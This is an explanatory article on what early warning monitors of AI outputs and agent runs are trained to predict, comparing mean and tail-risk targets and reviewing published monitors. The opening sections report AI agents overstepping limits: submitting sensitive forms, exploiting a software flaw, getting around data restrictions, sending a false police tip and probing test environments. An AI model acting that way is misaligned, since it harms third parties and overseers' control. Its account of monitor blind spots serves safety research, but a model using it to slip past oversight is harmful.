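# Expected-value and tail-risk training targets for early warning monitors of AI behavior

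## What does an early warning monitor predict?

An early warning monitor is a program that reads an AI system's output while the system is still producing it, and scores how badly the finished output may turn out. The output may be a chat reply, which a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It may also be the record of an agent run, in which a model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. When the score gets high enough, the monitor raises an alarm, which triggers a response such as halting the output, passing the case to a stronger checker or calling in a human reviewer (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*).

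AI agents now take actions on real websites that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models submitted sensitive forms, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data. All of these cases have had minimal real-world impact so far. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that in one of them, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to make up example tasks and perform them on random web pages. The tip was marked as spam.

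### One run with ten endings

Suppose another agent with that assignment has opened a tip form and typed a name into the first field, but has not submitted the form. The prefix is everything up to this point, including the instructions, the pages the agent has read, and the actions it has taken. The run can continue in many ways from here, because a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random and websites do not always respond the same way. Each possible continuation to the end of the run is a completion.

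To see how a run might continue, a researcher can save its state and let the agent finish it several times. Each sampled completion is called a rollout, and M is the number of rollouts. Sampling rollouts requires only computing time for a chat reply, but for an agent it also requires a mock-up of the website, so that the rollouts don't send false tips to the police.

A safety judge, either a person or another model, then reads each finished run and gives it an outcome score H, where higher means more harm. The score can be binary, 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful, or it can be graded by severity. Suppose that M is 10 and the judge grades from 0 to 1. Six rollouts end with the agent closing the page, and score 0. Two end with the agent sending obvious test text, at 0.1 each. One ends with a made-up tip that goes to spam, at 0.2. In the last one the agent sends a believable accusation against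 a real person, and detectives follow it up: 0.9. These numbers are invented, and the rest of the section uses them:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9

The monitor doesn't have this list during a live run, so it must score the prefix alone. Developers usually generate rollouts earlier, when they prepare the training data, because finishing every live run ten times at every step would take far more compute. Suppose the monitor outputs 0.13 for the half-filled form, and its operator has set the threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm, to 0.3. The monitor raises no alarm, and the agent keeps typing. The monitor then scores each longer prefix and compares the score with the threshold until the run ends or an alarm goes off.

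### Judging, detecting and warning

People use the word "monitor" for three different jobs, distinguished by how they relate to the onset, the point in a run at which the harm or failure begins. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) makes these distinctions for language model responses, and they also apply to agent runs.

A monitor can judge finished runs, which is useful for an investigation but too late to stop anything that happened in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. After finding that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, the company searched roughly 481 million stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

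A monitor can also detect harm that is already under way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is detection if the attempt itself counts as the failure, but a last-moment warning if the failure begins only when the command reaches an outside system.

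An early warning is an alarm that comes before the onset of a failure. De Negri and colleagues point out that only such an alarm leaves time to stop, steer or resample the output before any of the failure exists. Their experiments show how little performance on the other two jobs can reveal about early warning. They studied repetition loops, a mild failure with a clear first token, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Because every looping response reaches that limit, a rule that looked only at length separated looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, but it fired at the very last token, too late to give any warning. The team also trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to fire ahead of the loop. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset on two of the three language models, but after the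 onset on the third.

Judging and detecting both concern text that already exists, so a careful enough reader can point to any harm in it. Before the harm begins, one harmless-looking prefix is worse than another only because of what tends to come after it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that has got as far as "To build a bomb, first you must". A monitor that looks for the first explicit violation may well pass this prefix, since it doesn't contain one yet. A forecasting monitor will give it a high score if most of the likely continuations are harmful.

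Training a monitor to make this kind of forecast does not require rollouts. The probes for repetition loops learned from ordinary recorded responses, in which the label switched from 0 to 1 at 256 tokens before the loop began. Similar prefixes occur in responses that loop and in responses that do not. A probe that cannot tell these prefixes apart does best by outputting roughly the share that go on to loop, which is a forecast about the possible completions.

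The three jobs also converge as a run goes on. Once the agent has sent the false accusation, assuming it cannot take it back, every remaining completion contains that harm, so all ten scores are high. At the end of the run, only one completion remains, and its score is H.

### Ten scores, one number

Before that point, a prefix has a distribution of possible outcomes, and the ten scores are a small sample from it. The distribution depends on the model and its sampling settings as well as the text of the prefix. If a different model continued from the same half-filled form, or the same model sampled with more randomness, the scores would be different. Most monitors output a single number, so a monitor's developers have to choose which feature of the distribution that number should describe. This feature is the training target, the quantity that the monitor learns to output for a prefix.

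Four candidates come up again and again.

- The mean, or expected value, is the average outcome score over the completions: E[H | prefix]. With M rollouts the estimate is (H₁ + … + H_M) / M, which for the ten scores is 1.3 / 10 = 0.13. If the judge's scores are binary, the mean is just the probability of harm.
- The maximum is the worst score among the rollouts: max(H₁, …, H_M) = 0.9.
- The quantile at level τ is the smallest outcome score that at least a share τ of completions do not exceed: Q(τ) = min{h : P(H ≤ h | prefix) ≥ τ}. Finance calls it value-at-risk. Nine of the ten scores are 0.2 or lower, so Q(0.9) = 0.2. Q(0.5), the median, is 0, and Q(0.95) is 0.9.
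- CVaR at level α, short for conditional value-at-risk, is the average outcome score over the worst share α of completions. In symbols, CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1. At α = 0.2 it covers the worst two scores, which gives (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55.

The integral in the last definition handles values of α that don't correspond to a whole number of completions. At α = 0.15, the worst score counts in full and the next worst counts by half, so CVaR is (0.9 + 0.1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. At α = 1, every completion counts, so CVaR is the mean, 0.13. At α = 0.1, only the worst score counts, so CVaR equals the maximum.

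The same half-filled form gets a mean of 0.13, a Q(0.9) of 0.2, a CVaR(0.2) of 0.55 and a maximum of 0.9. All four are correct, because they measure different things. If the worst ending scored 0.3 instead of 0.9, the mean would fall to 0.07 and CVaR(0.2) to 0.25, but Q(0.9) would stay at 0.2, because it marks where the worst tenth begins and doesn't depend on how bad the endings get beyond that point. The maximum also depends on M, the number of rollouts the researcher draws. Drawing more can raise it but never lower it, so a maximum means little without M.

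The mean is the expected-value target, and Kavumba and colleagues use it. They state explicitly that a prefix whose completions are usually benign gets a low target, even if the run it came from ended badly. Tail-risk targets depend mainly on the worst completions. Examples are the maximum, a high quantile, and CVaR at a small α. How much the two kinds of target differ depends on how rare and how severe the bad endings are.

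### Target, loss and threshold

The training target is one of three things that a developer can change, and it is easy to confuse with the other two.

The loss is the formula that measures how far the monitor's output is from its training labels. Training adjusts the monitor to make the loss small, so changing the loss can change what the monitor learns from the same data. Suppose the developers skip the averaging and train on the ten raw scores, each paired with the same prefix, and call the monitor's output v. If the loss is the squared error (v − H)², its average over the ten scores is smallest at v = 0.13, the mean. If the loss is the absolute error |v − H|, its average is smallest at v = 0, the median, since more than half of the scores are 0.

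Binary cross-entropy, a common loss for outputs between 0 and 1, has the same minimizer as the squared error. For one outcome, the loss is −H log v − (1 − H) log(1 − v). Averaging over completions replaces H with its mean m, giving −m log v − (1 − m) log(1 − v). The derivative with respect to v is −m/v + (1 − m)/(1 − v), which is zero only when v = m. A monitor trained on the 0-or-1 results of single runs therefore also has an expected-value target, even if its developers never specified one.

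When the labels are raw outcomes, the loss determines which summary the monitor learns. The choice of loss matters less when the developers have already reduced the ten scores to one label. If they label the prefix with the maximum score, 0.9, all three losses pull v towards 0.9.

The threshold is applied after training and doesn't change the scores. Schirmer and colleagues describe one of the simplest rules, which keeps the threshold fixed for the whole run and raises an alarm at the first step where the score crosses it. (Their score measures safety, so the alarm goes off when it falls too low.) The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of harmful runs on which it never does. If H is graded, calculating these rates requires first deciding how high H must be for a run to count as harmful.

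Both rates count runs, and one threshold crossing anywhere in a run is enough to flag it, so a long harmless run has many chances to trigger a false alarm. Whether an alarm counts as false depends on how the run actually ended. If one in ten completions of a prefix is harmful and the monitor raises an alarm there, that alarm will count as false about nine times out of ten, even if it was sensible.

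To set the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of labelled runs held out from training. De Negri and colleagues choose a maximum false-alarm rate and use the lowest threshold that stays within it. With 200 harmless calibration runs and a limit of 5%, at most 10 of those runs may set off an alarm. The operator therefore takes the highest score from each run and sets the threshold just above the eleventh highest of these scores.

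Lowering the threshold catches more harmful runs but also causes more false alarms, and it cannot make up for a score that contains too little information. Schirmer and colleagues applied the same thresholding methods to two scores while a small language model, Mistral-7B, worked through mathematics problems, counting a wrong answer as a failure. One score came from a separate model that checks each step of the reasoning, and the other came from Mistral's own confidence in its words. With false-alarm rates near 30% for both, the monitors using the step checker caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those using Mistral's confidence caught around half.

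A threshold also cannot change the order in which the monitor ranks prefixes. Suppose a second prefix has ten completions that all score 0.2, meaning a nuisance is certain and nothing worse can happen. Its mean is 0.2, above the 0.13 of the half-filled police form, so if the monitor scores by the mean, any threshold low enough to raise an alarm on the police form also raises one on the nuisance. If it scores by CVaR(0.2), the police form gets 0.55 and the nuisance gets 0.2, so a threshold of 0.3 stops the police form and lets the nuisance through.

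## When does an average hide a rare catastrophe?

Scoring by the mean ranked the half-filled police form below a nuisance that was certain to occur, but scoring by CVaR(0.2) ranked it above. The two targets can disagree like this only when harm comes in degrees. If the safety judge gives every finished run either a 0 or a 1, the mean contains all the information in a tail-risk target, and usually more.

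### Harm as a yes-or-no outcome

Binary scores are common. Developers who train a monitor on records of agent runs often have only a final success or failure label for each run. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a method for training such monitors, addresses this problem.

Let p be the probability that a prefix ends in catastrophe, so that H is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The mean of H is p. If p is smaller than α, the worst share α of completions includes every catastrophe, and catastrophes make up p/α of that share. If p is at least α, that share consists entirely of catastrophes. So CVaR(α) = min(1, p/α). The quantile Q(τ) is 0 when p is at most 1 − τ and 1 when p is larger.

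| Probability of catastrophe | Mean | CVaR(0.05) | Q(0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

No column falls as p rises, and the mean determines the other two columns. Any alarm rule based on those two therefore has an exact equivalent based on the mean. For example, an alarm at a CVaR(0.05) of 0.5 goes off at the same prefixes as an alarm at a mean of 0.025, and an alarm on Q(0.95) goes off wherever the mean is above 0.05.

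CVaR(0.05), the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, doesn't always determine the probability of a catastrophe. It is 1 for both a 6% risk and a 90% risk, so an operator can't use it to send the first to a reviewer and halt the run for the second. The maximum over M rollouts preserves more information about the risk, p, because its expected value, 1 − (1 − p)^M, keeps rising with p. But it flattens out quickly, and with ten rollouts it is already 0.97 at p = 0.3.

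With binary outcomes, then, an average cannot hide a catastrophe that a tail target would reveal. If a developer replaces the mean with CVaR(0.05) and leaves the threshold at 0.5, the monitor may catch many more bad runs, but with exact scores, lowering the old monitor's threshold to 0.025 would have caught the same ones.

This equivalence holds for the exact targets, but a trained monitor only approximates its target. Suppose it confuses a 1% risk with a 0.1% risk. The squared error is 0.009² = 0.000081 if the target is the mean, and 0.18² = 0.0324, or 400 times as much, if the target is CVaR(0.05). Because the CVaR target spreads small risks further apart, training on it may make the monitor estimate them more accurately, though this would need to be tested. Any gain would come from the learning process, since the target itself contains no extra information.

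### Two prefixes with the same average

Now suppose harm varies in severity. Prefix A always leads to a harm of 1, for example when the agent sends the police obvious test text that somebody has to delete. Prefix B leads to a harm of 100 in 1% of runs, when the police act on a false accusation, and to no harm in the rest. Both prefixes have a mean harm of 1.

CVaR(0.05), the average score over the worst 5% of completions, is 1 for A because every completion scores 1. It is 20 for B, because the worst five in a hundred completions are one catastrophe scoring 100 and four harmless endings scoring 0. The quantile Q(0.95) wrongly ranks A as worse than B. It is 1 for A and 0 for B, because 99% of B's completions are harmless, and it would stay 0 however high the catastrophe scored.

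In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) attribute this failure to the quantile being only the smallest loss in the worst share of cases. They also warn that averaging every outcome at least as bad as the quantile can give the wrong value for CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. This method works for smooth distributions but can fail when many completions share the same score, which is normal for a monitor because most completions of most prefixes score 0. For prefix B, the 95% quantile is 0 and every completion is at least that bad, so the method gives 1, the plain mean, instead of the tail average.

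There is a more general argument against the quantile. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called measures that have them coherent. With higher numbers meaning more harm, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if one prospect never does more harm than another, its risk is no higher.
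- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount of harm to every outcome raises the risk by that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every harm doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two prospects together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

The quantile is not subadditive, meaning that the quantile of combined harm can exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. If two independent agent runs each have a 4% chance of causing harm 100, each has a Q(0.95) of 0. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the Q(0.95) of their combined harm is 100. An operator who added up the separate scores would conclude that the pair carried no risk. CVaR(0.05) is 80 for each run and about 103 for the pair, well under the sum of 160.

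Acerbi and Tasche think so little of measures that fail the test that they refuse to call them risk measures at all. For a monitor that scores one run at a time, subadditivity seems less important than the quantile's blindness to the size of the catastrophe. Coherence also can't settle the choice between the mean and CVaR, because both are coherent. (CVaR does have a practical drawback: no loss function on single outcomes has CVaR alone as its minimizer, as Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, explains.)

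### How a capped scale loses the catastrophe

So far the mean has treated A and B as equally bad. That may be a mistake, but it doesn't hide B, because any threshold that catches A also catches B. But if the judge's scale stops at 10, every harm above 10 scores 10. Prefix A still has a mean of 1, while B's mean drops to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor now raises an alarm on every A and no B. The averaging is still correct, but the cap removed nine tenths of B's harm before the mean was taken.

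Prefix A gets 1 on every target in the table below, however low the cap. Prefix B gets the following scores:

| Top of the scale | Mean | CVaR(0.05) | Q(0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 |

CVaR(0.05) still ranks B above A with a cap of 10 but not with a cap of 1, and the two tie at a cap of 5. A tail target can therefore make up for only some of the severity lost to the cap. A binary judge that labels any harm as 1 also produces the bottom row, and makes A look a hundred times worse than B. If the judge reserves 1 for catastrophes, A scores 0 and B scores 0.01, which reverses the order.

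An average can hide a rare catastrophe when the scoring scale compresses large harms toward small ones. A hard cap does this, and so does a five-point rating on which A's nuisance gets 1 and B's catastrophe gets 5, which gives B a mean of 0.05. A scale from 0 to 1 doesn't cause this problem if it is made by dividing every harm by 100, since both prefixes then have a mean of 0.01 and stay equal.

The monitor that Kavumba and colleagues trained learns from a judge that gives scores from 0 to 1. Whether that range compresses severity depends on what the scores mean, which is often left undefined. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which calibrates automatic toxicity scores against human ratings, notes that machine scores have no inherent scale. In its example, a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace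 conversation but acceptable in a historical study. If 0.85 reflects the judge's confidence that a text is toxic, it doesn't measure how much damage the text would do.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, compares treating a disaster as a yes-or-no event to health insurance that pays a lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. The comparison suggests that judges should record how bad each finished run was, as well as whether it crossed a threshold.

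A developer might instead keep a binary monitor and multiply its predicted probability of harm by a typical severity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a similar formula for an AI agent's expected harm, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. Nagaraj and Lee warn that these factors tend to rise together. Suppose one prefix has a 1% chance of harm 1, and another has a 9% chance of harm 99. Multiplying by a typical severity of 50 gives the dangerous prefix an expected harm of 4.5, about half its true value of 8.91, and the mild one 0.5 instead of 0.01.

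### The case for the average

Suppose the severity scale is right and an alarm halts the run, preventing all the harm ahead. Halting causes a loss of c, measured in the same units as harm. Without an alarm, the expected loss is the mean harm, m. Raising the alarm therefore lowers the expected loss exactly when m is greater than c, whatever the shape of the harm distribution.

A tail target can raise alarms on the wrong prefixes when the goal is to reduce average harm. Suppose prefix C has a 0.2% chance of harm 100, and prefix D always ends in harm 3. CVaR(0.05) is 4 for C and 3 for D, so an operator who ranks by CVaR and has time for ten reviews will choose ten prefixes like C. Those reviews prevent 2 units of harm on average, whereas reviewing ten like D would prevent 30.

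An operator who treats A and B as equally bad is risk-neutral. The usual defence is that rare losses average out over many runs. Ten thousand independent runs from prefix B produce about 100 catastrophes, give or take 10, so the total harm will be close to the 10,000 that as many runs from A would cause.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the runs share one model with one flaw, and the flaw affects either all of them or none, the total is 0 with probability 99% and a million with probability 1%. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, centre their argument on this kind of common shock. They argue that adding more agents built on the same model does not spread the risk. A tail target for single prefixes doesn't help with this problem either, because B's CVaR(0.05) is 20 whether the runs fail separately or together.

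Defenders of the average have a better reply to people who fear large losses: the severity scale can give large harms extra weight. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, averages the utility of outcomes, and utility need not be proportional to harm. If the judge scores a harm of size H as H^1.5, prefix A still gets 1, but B gets 0.01 × 1000 = 10. The monitor still predicts a mean, but now B ranks well above A. A capped scale makes B look better than A, although both do the same harm on average. An operator who uses one is therefore acting as if they preferred B's gamble, which few would knowingly do.

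### The case against

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality*, argues that rational people may also care about "global" properties of an option, such as its worst possible outcome. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that her theory uses a risk function to adjust the weight given to probabilities, and that expected utility is the special case in which this function is a straight line. CVaR also reweights probabilities, replacing p with min(1, p/α) in the binary case.

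This permits attitudes that no severity scale can reproduce. Under the mean, cutting a risk from 1% to 0 is worth as much as cutting it from 51% to 50%. Under CVaR(0.05), the first cut is worth 0.2 and the second nothing. Many people value certainty in roughly this way. But CVaR(0.05) also assigns no value to cutting a risk from 90% to 6%, which is hard to defend as an attitude to catastrophe. Buchak's argument shows that departing from the mean can be rational, but it doesn't settle whether this departure is.

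Irreversible harm is a more practical worry. Banks cover expected losses through pricing and provisions, and hold capital against losses far beyond the average. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this works because money can replace lost money. A reserve cannot, however, retrieve a leaked dataset. They prove that for this kind of harm, no amount of detection and rollback can substitute for making the action impossible beforehand.

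The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the action, which is false if a monitor halts the run in time. But if an agent can get from a harmless-looking prefix to an irreversible action in one step, no training target will help. Irreversibility alone also doesn't show that averaging is wrong, because the severity number may just need to be much larger to include everything the loss rules out later.

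The catastrophe's severity may be unknown. If it could be 100 or 1,000 in prefix B, B's mean could be 1 or 10. An operator who considers both equally likely can use 5.5, but one who has no idea how likely they are can't calculate a mean. Severity is even harder to set when harms differ in kind. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a breach of the rules, and say that fixing one hides a value judgement inside a constant. A tail target has the same problem, since CVaR averages the same severity numbers.

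Some operators don't want to trade harms against each other. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophic behavior as behavior that must never occur in the real world. A mean over all harms fits this definition poorly, because enough small nuisances can outweigh one catastrophe. CVaR at a fixed α has the same fault to a lesser degree, as the example of prefixes A and B showed when the cap was 1. A limit on the probability of catastrophe, such as one in ten thousand, is easier to enforce with a second, binary score that counts only catastrophes. The mean of that score is the probability of catastrophe, so averaging it is the right way to enforce the limit.

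### Fat tails

The arguments so far assume that the mean exists and that we can estimate it from data. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that these assumptions fail for an important class of harms, those with fat tails. A harm is fat-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a large value h shrinks only about as fast as 1/h^k as h grows. A smaller tail exponent k means a fatter tail.

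If k is 1 or less, the sample average has no finite mean to approach. If k is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite, but the sample average approaches it extremely slowly. For k of about 1.13, which corresponds to the familiar "80/20" pattern, Taleb and colleagues estimate that it takes 10^14 observations to match the reliability of 30 observations from a normal distribution. They conclude that discussing the best alarm system based on averages is meaningless when k is 2 or less, because the usual estimates of false alarms and missed catastrophes are also misleading. They point out that Dutch engineers design dykes for extreme sea levels rather than the average one.

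Knowing the probability of a disaster does not fix this. In the article on binary forecasts, Taleb compares the true expected harm above a threshold K with a common shortcut, K times the probability of exceeding it. For thin-tailed harms, the two agree as K grows. For fat-tailed harms, the true value is larger by a factor of k/(k − 1), which is about 7.7 when k is 1.15. At that k, a monitor with perfect probabilities would understate the expected harm almost eightfold if its developers scored every disaster at K, the minimum harm that counts as a disaster.

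These problems also affect CVaR, so they are not a reason to prefer it. CVaR is infinite whenever the mean is. When the mean is finite but unstable, the instability comes from the few largest observations, and CVaR depends on them even more heavily. Taleb and colleagues recommend taking precautions early and studying the shape of the tail with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

They also restrict their call for precaution to systemic risks that multiply, and their main evidence is about pandemics, where each case causes further cases. Self-copying malicious code that an agent released might spread in this way, but a false tip to the police doesn't.

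A judge's score between 0 and 1 cannot have a fat tail, because its variance is never more than 0.25. Its sample average therefore converges reliably, but if the top of the scale cuts off most of the harm, that average understates the expected harm.

### Why a monitor trained on averages lets B through

A monitor trained on averages can miss prefix B in several ways, and each calls for a different repair.

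The monitor may have learned from compressed severity scores. On the scale that stops at 10, its output of 0.1 for prefix B is the correct mean. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch B, but it would also catch every prefix that is certain to end in a harm of 0.1. Rescoring the finished runs on a scale that doesn't compress large harms would fix this. A tail target helps if the compression is mild.

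The threshold may be too high. On the full scale, the monitor outputs 1 for B, again correctly, but the operator has set the alarm at 2. Lowering the threshold below 1 fixes this without retraining. Thresholds can easily be too high for rare catastrophes because operators usually set them by counting false alarms, and an alarm at B counts as false 99 times out of 100, whichever target produced the score.

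Or the monitor may have misjudged a small probability. The severity scale and the threshold are fine, but it outputs 0.1 for B because it estimates the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% instead of 1%. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply by Taleb's side in a dispute with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, emphasizes that a small, controlled error in a probability can become an unlimited error in the quantity that matters. An error of 0.9 percentage points changes the expected harm by 0.9 units if the catastrophe scores 100, and by 90 units if it scores 10,000.

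Ordinary training does little to make a monitor estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe accurately. The Alignment Research Center describes this difficulty in a related task, modelling the internal activity of a neural network. A feature that tracks lethality might reveal a lot about the chance of catastrophe but be almost useless for modelling typical inputs, so a model trained on a loss averaged over typical inputs may never learn it. The problem comes from averaging the loss over training examples, which developers would still be doing if they changed the monitor's target from the mean over completions to CVaR.

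The sampled rollouts may not include the catastrophe. Ten rollouts from prefix B are all harmless about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), and the mean, CVaR and maximum of their harm scores are then all 0.

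## What are existing monitors trained to predict?

A safety judge scores finished runs, but a monitor learns from prefixes, so its developers must decide what label each prefix gets. Suppose a chat reply of 200 tokens turns out harmful. The first 20 tokens are a polite opening that could lead anywhere, and the harmful instructions start at token 120. If a model finished the reply many times from different points, 5% of the completions would be harmful from token 20, 80% from token 100, and all of them from token 150. Published methods would label these three prefixes very differently:

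| Label given to the prefix | Token 20 | Token 100 | Token 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of sampled completions | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Verdict on the finished reply | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has harm begun? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Will harm begin within 30 tokens? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These labels come from one reply. A monitor trains on thousands of replies, so the score it learns for an opening also depends on how replies with similar openings turned out and on the loss function.

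### The average over sampled completions

StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues built to monitor chat replies, uses the labels in the first row. It is trained to predict the expected value from the first section, E[H | prefix], where the prefix includes the user's prompt and H is the safety judge's score between 0 and 1.

To estimate it, the team draws 16 rollouts per prefix, four from each of four open models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B). Another model, Qwen3Guard-8B-strict, scores the 16 finished replies, and the average score becomes the prefix's label. StreamGuard is a language model with a small extra output layer, which the team trains with cross-entropy to match these labels. Only the complete reply gets a label of 0 or 1, taken from the original dataset.

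Running sixteen rollouts at every token would take a lot of compute, so the team labels the early tokens densely and the later ones sparsely. A version that labeled only the first token and roughly every eighth token after it performed about as well as the main version.

The choice of models for the rollouts made more difference. With Llama 3 8B as the only source, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of unsafe replies on time and wrongly flagged 5.2% of a set of harmless replies that resemble unsafe ones. With Qwen2.5 7B as the only source, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. The same prefix can be riskier when one model continues it than when another does, so a label averaged over four models may not match the risk for the monitored model. Kavumba and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the 16 scores, including the maximum, but chose the mean as the best overall balance.

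### The verdict on the reply that was written

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers use the labels in the second row. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one monitor for users' prompts and another for the model's replies. The reply monitor scores the text at every token. It is trained on conversations that a language model wrote to fit a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Each conversation has one label y, which is 1 if the full reply is harmful and 0 if not, and the monitor learns to predict y from every prefix. Its loss is the sum of the cross-entropy between y and the score at each token, plus a term that maintains the model's ability to predict the next token.

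Over many replies, training on final verdicts gives a classifier the same probabilities as training on rollouts, because cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the average label. If 50 out of a thousand similar openings lead to harm, the classifier learns to output 0.05. This holds even though a single label can look wrong, as when the polite opening is labeled harmful because of what came 100 tokens later, while 95% of its completions are fine.

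Each final verdict amounts to a single rollout, so it is a noisier label than an average over several rollouts. When the true risk is 5%, the standard deviation of one 0-or-1 label is about 0.22, compared with about 0.05 for the average of 16. But a verdict only requires judging the reply once, so a developer can label more conversations with the same compute.

Pooling only gives the real probability if the training runs go wrong as often as real ones. In Sharma and colleagues' synthetic data, the developers control how many conversations are harmful. Suppose half of the training replies are harmful but only one in a thousand is in actual use, and that harmful and harmless replies each look the same in both settings. A classifier whose probabilities are exactly right on its training data will give 0.5 to an opening that carries no information about harm, although the real risk is 0.001. Where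 it outputs 0.99, the real risk is about 0.09. The order of the scores is still right, so an operator can set the threshold on real traffic, but the scores aren't probabilities of harm in use.

Rollouts largely avoid this problem. Sampling starts after the prefix, so how developers picked the prefix doesn't change how often its completions go wrong. Developers still need to sample from a model that behaves like the one they want to monitor.

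Sharma and colleagues also replaced the classifier's score at each token in the loss with the highest score so far, the running maximum. This matches how the classifier is used, where an alarm stops the reply and a lower score later can't undo it. They found that the change improves performance but can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring position receives a training signal. Training therefore starts with ordinary scores and shifts gradually to the running maximum, completing the shift three quarters of the way through.

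With the running maximum, the classifier's best output is no longer the probability that a reply is harmful. Suppose many training replies share the same 20-token opening, half of them become harmful, and the remaining 180 tokens make it obvious which ones. Without the running maximum, the best score v for the opening is 0.5. With it, a harmless reply keeps the score v for all 200 tokens and adds to the loss at each one. A harmful reply adds to the loss only during the opening, because its score can rise to 1 afterwards. The average loss per reply is then −10 log v − 100 log(1 − v), which is smallest at v = 10/110, or about 0.09. The classifier therefore learns to give ambiguous openings low scores and to raise the score only once the text is clearly harmful.

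This maximum is taken over positions in one text, not over the possible completions of a prefix, so it doesn't produce a tail-risk target. The same is true of the Google DeepMind probes described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Some of these use the score of the highest-scoring token in a user's prompt, so that a short harmful passage isn't missed in a long prompt. The probes check only complete prompts, so they don't forecast anything.

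### Predicting the verdict very early

Verdicts on final answers can also train monitors that act during the long chain of thought a reasoning model writes before it answers. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, cut these chains after each sentence, had the model write its answer from there, and used an automated judge to label the answer safe or unsafe. The label for the first 20 sentences therefore comes from a single rollout in which the model answered right after those sentences, skipping the rest of its reasoning.

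The team then trained linear probes on the model's activations and tested whether the probes could predict the answer that followed the full chain. The team scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the safe answers and rarely mistakes an unsafe answer for a safe one. F1 rose roughly linearly, from about 50 out of 100 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end of the chain.

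Probes trained only on answers given immediately after the visible reasoning were better at predicting later answers than probes trained to predict those later answers. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's decision to comply or refuse may be largely settled early on. If so, training a probe on the model's immediate answer can also teach it to forecast later ones. This may not hold for accidents in agent runs, where much of what goes wrong depends on websites and tools the model hasn't encountered yet.

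In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict the verdict on a full reply from the model's internal state after a single token. They generate one reply per prompt, have three language models judge it, and keep it only if all three agree. Their monitor had the best F1 in nine of the ten combinations of five benchmarks and two target models, although some competing monitors could use the first ten tokens.

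Requiring agreement makes the labels cleaner but removes the borderline replies, so the monitor learns to predict the probability of harm only among clear-cut cases. Wang and colleagues also flag a reply only if its score is at least 0.5, so a well-calibrated monitor would not flag a reply with a 40% chance of harm.

### Whether harm has begun

Other developers label prefixes by whether the text is already harmful. The best-known example is Qwen3Guard-Stream, from the Qwen team at Alibaba. According to Kavumba and colleagues, its labels mark the first token at which a reply becomes unsafe. Prefixes that end before that token count as safe, and those that reach it count as unsafe or controversial. A monitor that learned these labels perfectly would flag harm only once it appeared in the text, so it would not forecast harm.

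Kavumba and colleagues point out that finding the boundary requires rollouts and judging, and that its position depends on how a particular model splits text into tokens. Labels that attach to stretches of text are easier to reuse. When the team trained Google's small Gemma 3 1B model on labels made for Llama 3, the model missed only 3.5% of unsafe replies.

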